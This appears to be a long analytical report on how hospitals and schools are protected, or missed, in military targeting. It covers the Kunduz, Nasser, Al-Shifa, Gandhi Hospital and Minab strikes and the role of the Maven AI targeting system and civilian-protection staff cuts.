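Some hospitals never get on the list. Analysts cannot map everything at once, so they start with the areas around places already on a target list. If there is no target list and the command has not marked any areas of special interest, they start with the national capital, then move to regional capitals, cities of more than 250,000 people, those of more than 100,000, those of more than 20,000, and finally everywhere else. The invented hospital is in the fifth of these six groups, and a village clinic is in the last. This order makes sense for planned strikes, where staff know months ahead which districts matter, but much less sense for a drone that follows fighters from village to village.

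War also creates new hospitals and moves old ones. When the hypothetical hospital moves to a school across town, the list becomes wrong about both buildings. It still shows the empty building as a hospital, which may shield whoever moves in, and it doesn't show that the school now houses patients. The school may still be listed as a school, since schools are also in Category I. In that case the error matters mainly if someone accuses the occupants of misuse, because nobody will think to give the warning that a hospital is owed.

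Old records are harder to spot than missing ones. The Joint Chiefs say that before a strike, commands should make sure the images behind the collateral damage estimate are no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander can extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs add that the rule does not imply any "refresh" standard for the database. So an estimate can combine an image from last week with a record that nobody has updated for years.

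A recent image can confirm that a building is still standing, but it may not show that the building has become a hospital. Much can also change during ninety days of a siege. Early reports attributed the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 to outdated intelligence, which suggests that even a rich and experienced force can make this kind of mistake on the first day of a war.

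The harm from a wrong code depends on which code it is. A hospital miscoded as a school stays in Category I, but one miscoded as a barracks drops out of the search that produces the no-strike list and may turn up in a search for targets. Hospitals on military bases are most at risk because they can share an identification number with the base, leaving only the code, the suffix and perhaps the name to distinguish them.

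A correct entry is also useless if the person who fires never sees it. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that delays in passing on changes raise the risk of unintended harm, and they order commanders to send the list down to every level. Even so, allies who work from an e-mailed copy and aircraft that took off before the last update may have an outdated list. In 2015, an American gunship crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on the no-strike list, after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building. The crew did not have the list on board, which was one of several failures behind the mistake.

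Software could fix some of these problems fairly easily. It can compare codes with public maps, flag old records and send updates to a cockpit within seconds. An autonomous weapon could carry the whole list and check it at the moment of firing, more consistently than a tired crew would. But it would inherit every gap in the list, and it would have no analyst who might remember that a nearby school has been full of wounded people for months.

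### Fewer people and more software

From 2022 the Pentagon was building up a staff who might have caught such errors. Their job was to question targets and gather information about civilian life around them, though they did not keep the no-strike lists. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes plans that included real-time mapping of where civilians were. Some commands had "red teams", independent staff who argue against the prevailing view of a target, partly to prevent mistaken identification. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was the hub of the effort, and it trained staff, collected lessons and built tools.

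In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), nine chose the mildest of his three options, a 65 per cent cut in staff, and two rejected all three. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The cuts went further, shrinking the whole programme from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command's team from 16 to one. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) puts Central Command's original team at 10, but also reports that one person is left.

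The Center had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of September, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The Pentagon calls this a reduction of about two thirds, but it is more than three quarters. Staffing was still at that level in July 2026. In April, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had proposed reviving the wider programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Defense One was still describing this as a proposal in August.

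The DoD Inspector General found in May 2026 that the department might not be complying with its policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Army had stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025. Without such a database, a command has trouble learning from its mistakes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept. Unless a strike on a hospital can be confirmed, nobody will check whether the hospital was on the no-strike list.

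None of this proves that the cuts led to any particular strike. The programme was young and already had problems before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General lists slow hiring and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to decide which office was responsible for which task. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. The best evidence that the cuts matter is that commanders asked to keep these people, even though they had reason to want fewer obstacles to striking targets.

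Meanwhile the Center built a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence contractor Palantir that the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets. The layer adds information about civilians to commanders' shared map, for use in targeting, planning and civil affairs. A current defence official told The Intercept that it gave civilians a "better layer of protection". This is plausible because a hospital on the main screen is harder to overlook than one in a separate file. The Department of War does not say whether the layer draws on the no-strike list, who updates it or whether it has ever changed a decision to strike.

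The figure that has drawn the most attention, a time saving of 97 per cent, comes from a different tool. The Center also built a prototype AI assistant by connecting its reference material to the Army's AI platform, and tested it with Maven in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. The assistant cut the time one corps's civil affairs staff needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. The department gives neither the original time nor any measure of accuracy, so the figure doesn't show whether the faster checks caught bad records or missed hospitals. The exercise also had no enemy moving hospitals or jamming signals.

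Wes Bryant, who led the Center's work on assessing civilian harm until the department pushed him out in 2025, told The Intercept that the remaining staff do good work but that most of it is "neither institutionalized nor operationalized". He had blown the whistle on the cuts and is not a neutral witness, but a serving official endorsed his assessment.

Faster checks are valuable because commanders have less reason to avoid a check that takes minutes than one that takes weeks. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria, because some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Commanders facing such delays will look for ways round the check. The magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* also reports on a Palantir demonstration of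 software that combines several sources to judge whether civilians are in or beside a proposed target. But a fast check protects a hospital only if the records it uses are right, and people still have to verify them. Three Army corps have asked the Center for improved versions of the assistant, which its nine remaining staff would have to supply.

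## What went wrong in documented strikes on hospitals?

Armies rarely publish enough about a strike on a hospital to show which step of the targeting process failed. The main exception is the American attack on MSF's trauma centre in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. The US military interviewed more than 65 witnesses and released much of what it found, and MSF kept a log of its calls and messages during the attack.

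### Kunduz: the wrong building

The US military had this hospital's correct coordinates and had entered them properly in its no-strike database, according to US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The hospital had been open since 2011 and employed 460 people. When the Taliban and government forces began fighting over the city in late September, MSF e-mailed the coordinates again to the Pentagon, the US Army in Kabul and two Afghan ministries. Both American recipients replied that they had passed them on, according to MSF (2015), the charity's internal review.

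On the night of the attack, 105 patients were in the hospital. MSF estimates that about 20 were wounded Taliban and three or four were wounded government fighters, whose presence did not affect the hospital's protection. The coordinator finished a security round at about 1:10 a.m. and reported no armed people in the compound. Some Afghan officials said afterwards that Taliban fighters had been using the hospital, but the American investigators concluded that the crew meant to hit a different target and did not give the alleged Taliban use as the reason for the strike.

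The aircraft was an AC-130U gunship, which circles a target and fires cannon from its side. It was supporting US special forces and an Afghan unit, and its intended target was a compound of the Afghan intelligence service that the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described the sequence of errors to reporters in November 2015:

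1. The crew took off early in answer to an emergency call, without the usual briefing and without the no-strike information for the area.
2. In flight, the aircraft's electronics failed, so the crew could no longer send video or exchange messages with headquarters.
3. The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved out to about eight miles from the city, where their targeting sensors were less accurate.
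4. They entered the coordinates of the Taliban-held compound, and the system pointed to an open field.
5. They looked for a large building near the field and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description that Afghan troops had given. The American commander on the ground could see neither building.
6. When the gunship returned to its normal orbit, the system pointed to the correct compound. The crew nevertheless went back to the building they had seen first.
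7. One minute before firing, they radioed the coordinates of that building to their headquarters at Bagram air base. The staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were those of a hospital.

So for a few minutes the targeting system was right and the crew overruled it. They had some reason to distrust it, because it had just sent them to an empty field, and CENTCOM's summary shows that they discussed the two buildings with the ground force before switching back. But they also had reasons to hesitate. Campbell said that they saw no hostile activity at the hospital, and that the ground commander lacked the authority to order the attack in those circumstances, whichever building it was.

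The crew also did not recognise the hospital from its appearance. MSF staff had put two of the charity's flags on the roof the day before, and the building was one of the few in the city with full electric light. CENTCOM points out that the building had no internationally recognised emblem, such as a red cross, that the crew could readily see at night. A lit building with a charity's flag on it is conspicuous from the street, but it may look like any other large building through a gunship's night-time sensors.

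### Why the calls did not stop the attack

The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF made its first call at 2:19, from Kabul to Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan. By 2:32 it had also reached the Red Cross, a UN office that liaises with armed forces and a Pentagon contact in Washington. None of these people controlled the aircraft, and at first the Americans they reached did not know whose aircraft was firing. The news passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander in Kunduz understood what the gunship was hitting. CENTCOM's summary has him halting the strike at about 2:38. (Campbell had said earlier that the crew had already stopped firing by the time anyone realised the mistake, in which case the calls achieved nothing at all.)

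CENTCOM judged that several of its personnel took inadequate steps during those minutes. At 2:52, an officer at Resolute Support texted MSF, "I'm sorry to hear that, I still do not know what happened."

MSF's staff said the attack lasted an hour or slightly more, ending between 3:00 and 3:15, while the American account puts it at half an hour. MSF's log partly supports the longer figure, since its Kabul office was still asking Resolute Support to stop the strikes at 2:56. But the log also shows that news could lag behind events. New York called Washington about "ongoing" strikes at 3:14, a minute after Kabul had told the UN that they were over. Half an hour is a large error for so many witnesses to share, though people sheltering beside a burning building could easily misjudge when the last shell landed.

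American investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. MSF (2016) later put the toll at 42 dead, 14 of them its own staff. The shells hit the main building, which housed the intensive care unit and operating theatres, and left the rest of the compound comparatively untouched.

MSF took this precision as a sign of intent. Its general director, Christopher Stokes, said in an MSF statement that to the people inside the hospital, the attack seemed meant "to kill and destroy", but he acknowledged that the charity did not know what the crew had seen. The precision fits the American account equally well, since a crew that believes it has found the enemy's headquarters will also aim carefully. Two days before the attack, a US official in Washington had asked MSF whether many Taliban were "holed up" in the hospital. This is harder to dismiss, because it shows that somebody in the government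 had the hospital in mind. Nothing made public shows that the suspicion reached the crew, but much of the evidence remains classified, and the military was investigating itself.

The commander in Afghanistan found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement. He did not find a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, faced possible discipline. The penalties ranged from retraining to removal from command, and no one was court-martialled.

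### What would have caught the Kunduz error

CENTCOM's remedies closely match the failures. According to CENTCOM (2016), aircraft systems now carry the no-strike database from take-off, so crews do not need a working radio link to receive it, and MSF received contact details for the American command centre. Carrying the database is a large improvement, but it would not necessarily have prevented the strike. The crew thought they were looking at an intelligence compound, so a hospital symbol on a map would have helped only if someone had compared the map with the building in the gunsight.

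Software can make that comparison if it uses the right coordinates. The order named the Taliban-held compound, 400 metres from the hospital, so a program that checked the order would not have flagged the strike. The program would have had to check where the guns were pointing. It would also have needed a margin for error, because the two points that MSF supplied, one for the main building and one for its office, lie about 40 metres apart, and the first was taken in front of the building, not at its centre. A margin of 50 or 100 metres would have covered the hospital without reaching the compound.

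Sensor error is the remaining difficulty. At eight miles out, the gunship's system was off by more than 300 metres, enough to confuse a hospital with a field. By the time the crew fired, however, they had returned to their normal orbit and read out the hospital's coordinates. A program at Bagram that compared those coordinates with the no-strike list would have found the match in less than a second. Someone would have had to type them in because the data link had failed, and the staff believed that troops urgently needed help. Even so, this case is about as favourable to an automatic check as any could be.

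### Nasser: a camera on the stairs

The Israeli forces that fired on Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis, in southern Gaza, knew that it was a hospital. On the morning of 25 August 2025, their tank fire hit an external staircase and killed Hussam al-Masri, a cameraman working for Reuters. Nine minutes later, more shells hit the same staircase, which had filled with rescuers and other journalists. The attack killed 22 people, including five journalists, and most died in the second round of fire.

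Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the strikes on Nasser Hospital a "tragic mishap". The military's initial inquiry, published the next day, found that Golani Brigade soldiers had identified a camera "positioned by Hamas" to watch Israeli troops, according to Long War Journal's *IDF conducts inquiry into strikes near Gaza’s Nasser Hospital* (2025). The military said it also had intelligence that Hamas used the hospital (Israel National News, 2025). The suspicion had some basis, since Israeli officials say that Hamas has used cameras to plan attacks. Directing attacks from a hospital is a standard example of an act harmful to the enemy.

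But the camera belonged to Reuters. The agency's *Visual evidence upends Israel’s official story for deadly attack on Nasser hospital* (2025) draws on more than 100 videos and photographs and interviews with over two dozen people. A military official confirmed to Reuters that the target was the camera shown in a still from Israeli drone footage. An Israeli who monitors the war dated the footage to about 2:15 p.m. on 21 August, and Reuters' archive shows al-Masri broadcasting from the staircase that day from 8:00 a.m. until 6:14 p.m. He had filmed from there at least 35 times since May, and Reuters was sending the pictures live to its clients.

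The official said the soldiers became suspicious because a "towel" covered the camera, and towels can hide equipment from heat sensors and from observation overhead. He also cited a "towel" on the head of a person sitting nearby. Reuters identified the first as al-Masri's prayer rug, which he used to keep heat and dust off the camera. The second was apparently the white headscarf of Mariam Dagga, a journalist who worked for the Associated Press and who also died in the attack. The official said the troops had cross-checked what they saw with other intelligence, but he did not describe that intelligence.

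The drone had recorded the camera over several days, but longer surveillance only gave the soldiers more pictures of a covered camera pointing towards their positions, all consistent with their theory. They needed a different kind of evidence, such as the name of the camera's owner. Reuters had given the military its teams' locations early in the war, including at Nasser, but stopped sending precise coordinates after Israeli strikes killed many journalists. The agency maintains that Israel knew news organisations worked from the hospital.

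A telephone call would probably have settled the question. The hospital's head of nursing told Reuters that the army had staff members' numbers and regularly called the director to ask about patients and supplies. He said that no warning came before the attack, and the military has not explained why. Even if the camera had belonged to Hamas, the soldiers had watched it for days, and Israeli rules treated the strike as one on a civilian site by troops who were not under fire, so it is hard to see what would have excused them from giving a warning. Under the Red Cross's reading of the law, they would still have had to give one.

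The same rules required approval from the head of Southern Command. The official told Reuters that the troops had acted without it, and did not say who gave the order.

The second round of fire is harder to explain than the first because the camera was already wrecked. About four minutes after the first hit, a freelance journalist filmed a small drone over the hospital. If its operator was watching, he would have seen people climbing the stairs to reach the casualties. Arab News' *Israel struck Gaza's Nasser Hospital at least 4 times during deadly attack* (2025) reports that the BBC counted at least four hits. Reuters' footage shows two munitions arriving a fraction of a second apart in the second attack, which may be why early reports gave a lower number. According to the Palestinian newspaper Al-Quds, the Associated Press also questioned the use of high-explosive tank shells instead of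 more precise guided weapons.

The military later said six of the dead had links to Hamas. The official who spoke to Reuters said that al-Masri and the other journalists were neither the target nor suspected of such ties. Mednick (2026), in *New details but no answers a year after an Israeli strike*, reports that one of the six was not on the hospital's casualty list and that two were medical or emergency workers. An Israeli soldier with knowledge of discussions about the military's response told her that the military could find no evidence linking the camera to Hamas, and that none of the six was the intended target. The soldier is anonymous, but his account agrees with what two news agencies had already established from pictures. A year after the attack, the military said only that it was still examining the incident.

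Checking the aim point against a no-strike list would have given the soldiers no new information. An electronic lock that only Southern Command could release might have done more, because it would have prevented them from firing without the approval they lacked. Southern Command's commander might still have accepted the soldiers' theory and released the lock. A tank crew can also fire by hand at anything it can see, so the lock would have had to be built into the gun, which few armies would accept.

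### Al-Shifa: how much military use?

The dispute over Al-Shifa, then Gaza's largest hospital, is about how much armed groups used it, not whether it was a hospital. There is good evidence that they did use it. In October 2023 the Israeli military publicly described it as the site of Hamas's main headquarters and showed an animation of bunkers under the wards. Israeli troops entered on 15 November and displayed rifles, other equipment and, soon afterwards, a tunnel. Hamas and hospital staff denied that the hospital had any military role.

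Neither account has held up well. In January 2024, US officials disclosed an intelligence assessment that Hamas and an allied group had used the complex to command some of their forces, store some weapons and hold at least a few hostages, and that the fighters had largely left before Israeli troops arrived. A month earlier, The Washington Post had examined the published evidence and found no immediate sign of military use in the rooms along the tunnel, and nothing connecting the tunnel to the five hospital buildings that the Israeli military had named.

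If the American assessment is right, someone at Al-Shifa committed acts harmful to the enemy. That alone would not make every ward a military objective, and the case for attacking any part of the hospital weakened when the fighters left. A claim that a hospital contains a "headquarters" can't be checked the way coordinates can, because its truth depends on what people were doing in particular rooms in a particular week. The best-informed outsiders had intercepted communications and months to study them, and their findings were still no more precise than "some" weapons and "a few" hostages.

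Myanmar's military made a comparable claim after one of its aircraft bombed the general hospital in Mrauk-U, in Rakhine State, on 10 December 2025, killing more than 30 people. It acknowledged the strike three days later, saying that armed groups had used the hospital as a base and that the dead were fighters and their supporters. Witnesses and aid workers said the dead were civilians. Whichever account is correct, the military's accusation could not serve as a warning because it came after the strike.

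### Gandhi Hospital: the building across the street

On the evening of 1 March 2026, early in the American and Israeli air war on Iran, an Israeli strike on a state broadcaster complex in Tehran damaged Gandhi Hospital across the street. Israel said it had aimed at a military facility in a neighbouring building, not the hospital. Iranian officials and state media described the hospital itself as a target. The World Health Organization called the harm "collateral damage" from nearby explosions (Farge and Le Poidevin, 2026, *Tehran hospital evacuated after explosions nearby, WHO says*). The position of the crater supports that description.

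Airwars (2026) has assembled 41 sources on the incident, including a CNN analysis of satellite images. CNN found a crater 40 feet wide beside the broadcaster's building and judged that a 2,000-pound bomb probably caused it. CNN gives such a bomb a lethal radius of about 1,000 feet, and the hospital, about 100 feet away, is well within it. A lethal radius is only a rough guide to the harm a bomb will do, since walls stop fragments and a bomb that explodes underground throws out fewer of them. The reported deaths were far fewer than the radius alone would suggest.

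Iran's health ministry reported that two young children died. Airwars did not find their names in local sources, and it is unclear from the reports whether they were in the hospital or nearby. One staff member needed surgery. The hospital's director said eight intensive-care patients and the newborns reached other hospitals unharmed.

Accounts of the damage vary widely. The Israeli military acknowledged "minor damage", while a medical assistant at a Tehran university said the hospital was completely destroyed. Photographs show collapsed interior walls, rubble at the main gate and patients' rooms full of glass, which is much more than minor damage but well short of total destruction. The head of Iran's Medical Council said the strike had destroyed the fertility department, and the director told parents that specialists had removed the embryos in time. The hospital also had to empty its 250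 beds, which are usually full, in one evening. A collateral damage estimate that counts only people killed or wounded by the blast would miss most of this harm.

This hospital is on ordinary street maps, so finding it did not require artificial intelligence. Either the planners overlooked it, which is unlikely, or they expected less damage than occurred, or they foresaw the damage and accepted it. Israel has not published its damage estimate, so outsiders can't tell which. If the planners expected too little damage, better modelling might have led them to choose a smaller bomb or a different angle of attack. If they foresaw the damage, the software had already given them an adequate estimate, and they had to decide whether the damage was proportionate.

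That decision depends partly on what the broadcaster was used for. The Israeli military called it the heart of the Revolutionary Guards' "machine of lies and repression", which describes propaganda more than military communications. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbian state television doubted that propaganda alone could make a station a military objective. Israel's case is stronger if the complex also carried military signals. Otherwise, the strike was unlawful regardless of how close the hospital was.

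### Which failures an automatic check could reach

The table assumes a working check that compares the actual aim point and expected blast area with an up-to-date list of hospitals just before firing. If there is a match, the check blocks the strike until a person with the proper authority approves it.

| Case | Failed link | Facts in dispute | Could the check have stopped the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
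| Kunduz, 2015 | The crew lacked the no-strike list, and headquarters did not match the coordinates to it. Calls to stop took too long to reach the commander. | How long the firing lasted, and whether anyone acted on suspicions about the hospital | Very probably, if it read the aim point and not the order |
| Nasser, 2025 | Troops mistook a news camera for a Hamas one, gave no warning by the hospital's account, and fired without the required approval. | What other intelligence the troops had, whether six of the dead had links to Hamas, and why the second round of fire followed | Possibly, by forcing the troops to seek approval, but not by identifying the hospital |
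| Al-Shifa, 2023 | The public evidence did not support the scale of military use that Israel claimed. | How much armed groups used the hospital, where and until when | No, because the attackers knew that it was a hospital and claimed that it had lost its protection |
| Gandhi Hospital, 2026 | Planners underestimated the damage to a hospital across the street or accepted it. | How severe the damage was, where the two children died, and whether the broadcaster was a military objective | Only if it imposed a firm limit on damage to hospitals; otherwise the commander could release it |

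Of the four strikes, Kunduz is the only one in which the attackers said they did not know they were hitting a hospital. It also has by far the fullest official record, probably because an army can admit a mistake more easily than it can publish its reasons for knowingly striking a hospital. Anyone who judges automatic checks mainly by Kunduz will therefore tend to overestimate how many strikes they would prevent.

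## What has happened where AI already helps choose targets?

On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and the same attack hit a nearby clinic. Planners had chosen the school building based on incorrect records, whereas at Kunduz the American records were right but the crew fired on the wrong building. The Minab attack came on the opening day of a war in which, according to press reports, the US military first used AI on a large scale to select targets. It is the best-documented recent failure of protected-site data in such a campaign.

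### Maven and the pace of the war

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to pick out objects in drone video automatically. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and Palantir took its place (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The programme produced computer-vision models, which detect vehicles, people and other objects in images, and the Maven Smart System, which puts drone, satellite, radar and text data on one screen.

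The platform is a decision-support system that can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

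Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Accounts differ on how much of this the language model did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes Claude as a summariser and thinks such models are a long way from making targeting decisions. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because software that summarises the intelligence on a thousand sites also influences which of them look worth attacking.

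American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the share of targets that Maven proposed is unknown.

### The strike on Minab

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to Just Security. There were three missiles according to its March analysis, and two according to a later account. After the first hit, the head teacher reportedly moved the surviving pupils to a prayer room and began phoning parents, and the next missile hit that room. If that is right, there was time between the missiles for someone to check what the first had done. Investigators have not said publicly whether anyone did, or whether the crew had programmed all the missiles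 in advance.

The weapons worked well. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR that the images showed "very precise targeting", with hits on almost every building in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards navy base. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* was also an early report that the clinic was among the buildings hit.

Reported death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. Iranian state media initially reported 165 deaths, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) puts the toll at 175 or more. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died, a total of 182. The figure for children may be a mix-up, because 168 circulated widely in Iran as the total number killed.

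Later counts are lower. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The later figures are probably closer to the truth, since forensic teams were still identifying remains in the summer. On any of these counts, most of the dead were children.

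### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, and an image from December 2025 shows people playing in the yard. These details come from *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a CNN report. The school also had brightly painted walls, a sports field and a website.

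The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to produce coordinates without checking it against current images, according to Just Security.

At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's report on a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The Modernized Integrated Database, as it is called, also holds the no-strike records. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database.

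The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, while CNN's sources said the intelligence was ten years out of date. The figures may describe different things, such as an image and a label. Either way, the age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake about the school, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the fence. Avoiding the mistake also required someone to look at the fence and ask why it was there.

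NPR found that the clinic, by contrast, was not walled off from the base until 2022 or 2023, so a picture from 2019 could not have shown the change. The clinic is also the closer parallel to a hospital. There is no public information on whether it had its own no-strike record, as a medical facility on a base should.

Commanders also had warnings, in both the old database and MARS, that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two sources told Cohen that senior commanders went ahead anyway for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, so staff did not have to search for them.

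In the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for more targets, according to Xinhua. Analysts were short of time, so they first updated the records of targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many less urgent targets kept their old records, including the one at Minab. That order was reasonable, but it didn't justify attacking targets whose records nobody had updated, and a strike on a low-priority fixed base could have waited a week.

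The warnings may also have been too general. If thousands of records carry the same notice that they need updating, the notice doesn't help anyone find the one that describes a school.

### Human error or AI?

The early reporting mostly blamed people. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, reported in March that an intelligence error was probably the cause. A week later, Albergotti went further and wrote that AI was not responsible. His sources argued that the military targeted the base deliberately, from a list it had compiled over decades, and said that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. He added that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school.

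In September, Bloomberg described the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan, officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, overstates the findings he describes, which include AI as one of several causes.

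These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the false record years before anyone connected a language model to Maven. American planners made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. But if Maven recommended the site, the claim that AI played no part looks weak. Just Security had predicted the likely mechanism in March. A program that reads an old military label will propose the building as a military target, and an officer may mistake the proposal for new analysis that independently confirms the label.

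Albergotti is probably right that software could have caught the error, if it had been given access to current images or public listings and told to look for signs that the record was wrong. The published evidence suggests that the military used its software mainly to find targets and speed up planning. Nobody has shown that the military also used it to look for reasons to remove a site from the target list.

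The full review might settle how much Maven contributed, but the Pentagon has not released it. Cohen reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. His sources said the usual in-depth intelligence assessment had not begun by early July, and that only a handful of officers could see the interviews with those involved. A US official told him that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that assessment, and that failures going back years had caused the delay. Whatever the reason, for months the officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the most detailed account of what had gone wrong.

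David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. He is very likely right, but we can't infer much about AI's role from that, because Maven leaves that decision to a person regardless.

Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that this strike and another American one may have been war crimes. The mission found that the school was the intended point of impact and that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Lawyers who think a war crime requires intent and knowledge will dispute that conclusion, but the ignored warnings make it harder to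 call the strike an innocent error.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Some targeting experts had suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and referring anomalies to a person. This is a sensible and inexpensive use of the technology, but its value depends on the software using sources that the target database doesn't draw on.

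### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. The most direct attempt to find out is a study that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

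| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 before Maven to just over 30 of 153 after it, but chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

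The study has no comparison group, and other things changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without the software. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

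Shabibi's study found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, and this finding has had the most attention. It is a fair reply to claims that Maven did reduce harm, but the figures don't show that Maven failed to help, because the looser rules could have hidden a benefit as easily as they could have caused the increase. Palantir told the journalists that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its published reply contained no figures to support this.

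According to Manson, Maven's first generation of models detected less than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the military first trained the models on drone footage it had collected there. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data from 2024, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and under 30 per cent accurate in bad weather or poor visibility. Models have improved a great deal since then. All these figures measure object recognition, which is a different task from deciding whether a building is a clinic.

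Better detection can also lead to more harm. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. Their friend Barakat, who survived but lost his right arm, said the three were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody correctly established who was in it. The men would not have been attacked if the software had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did.

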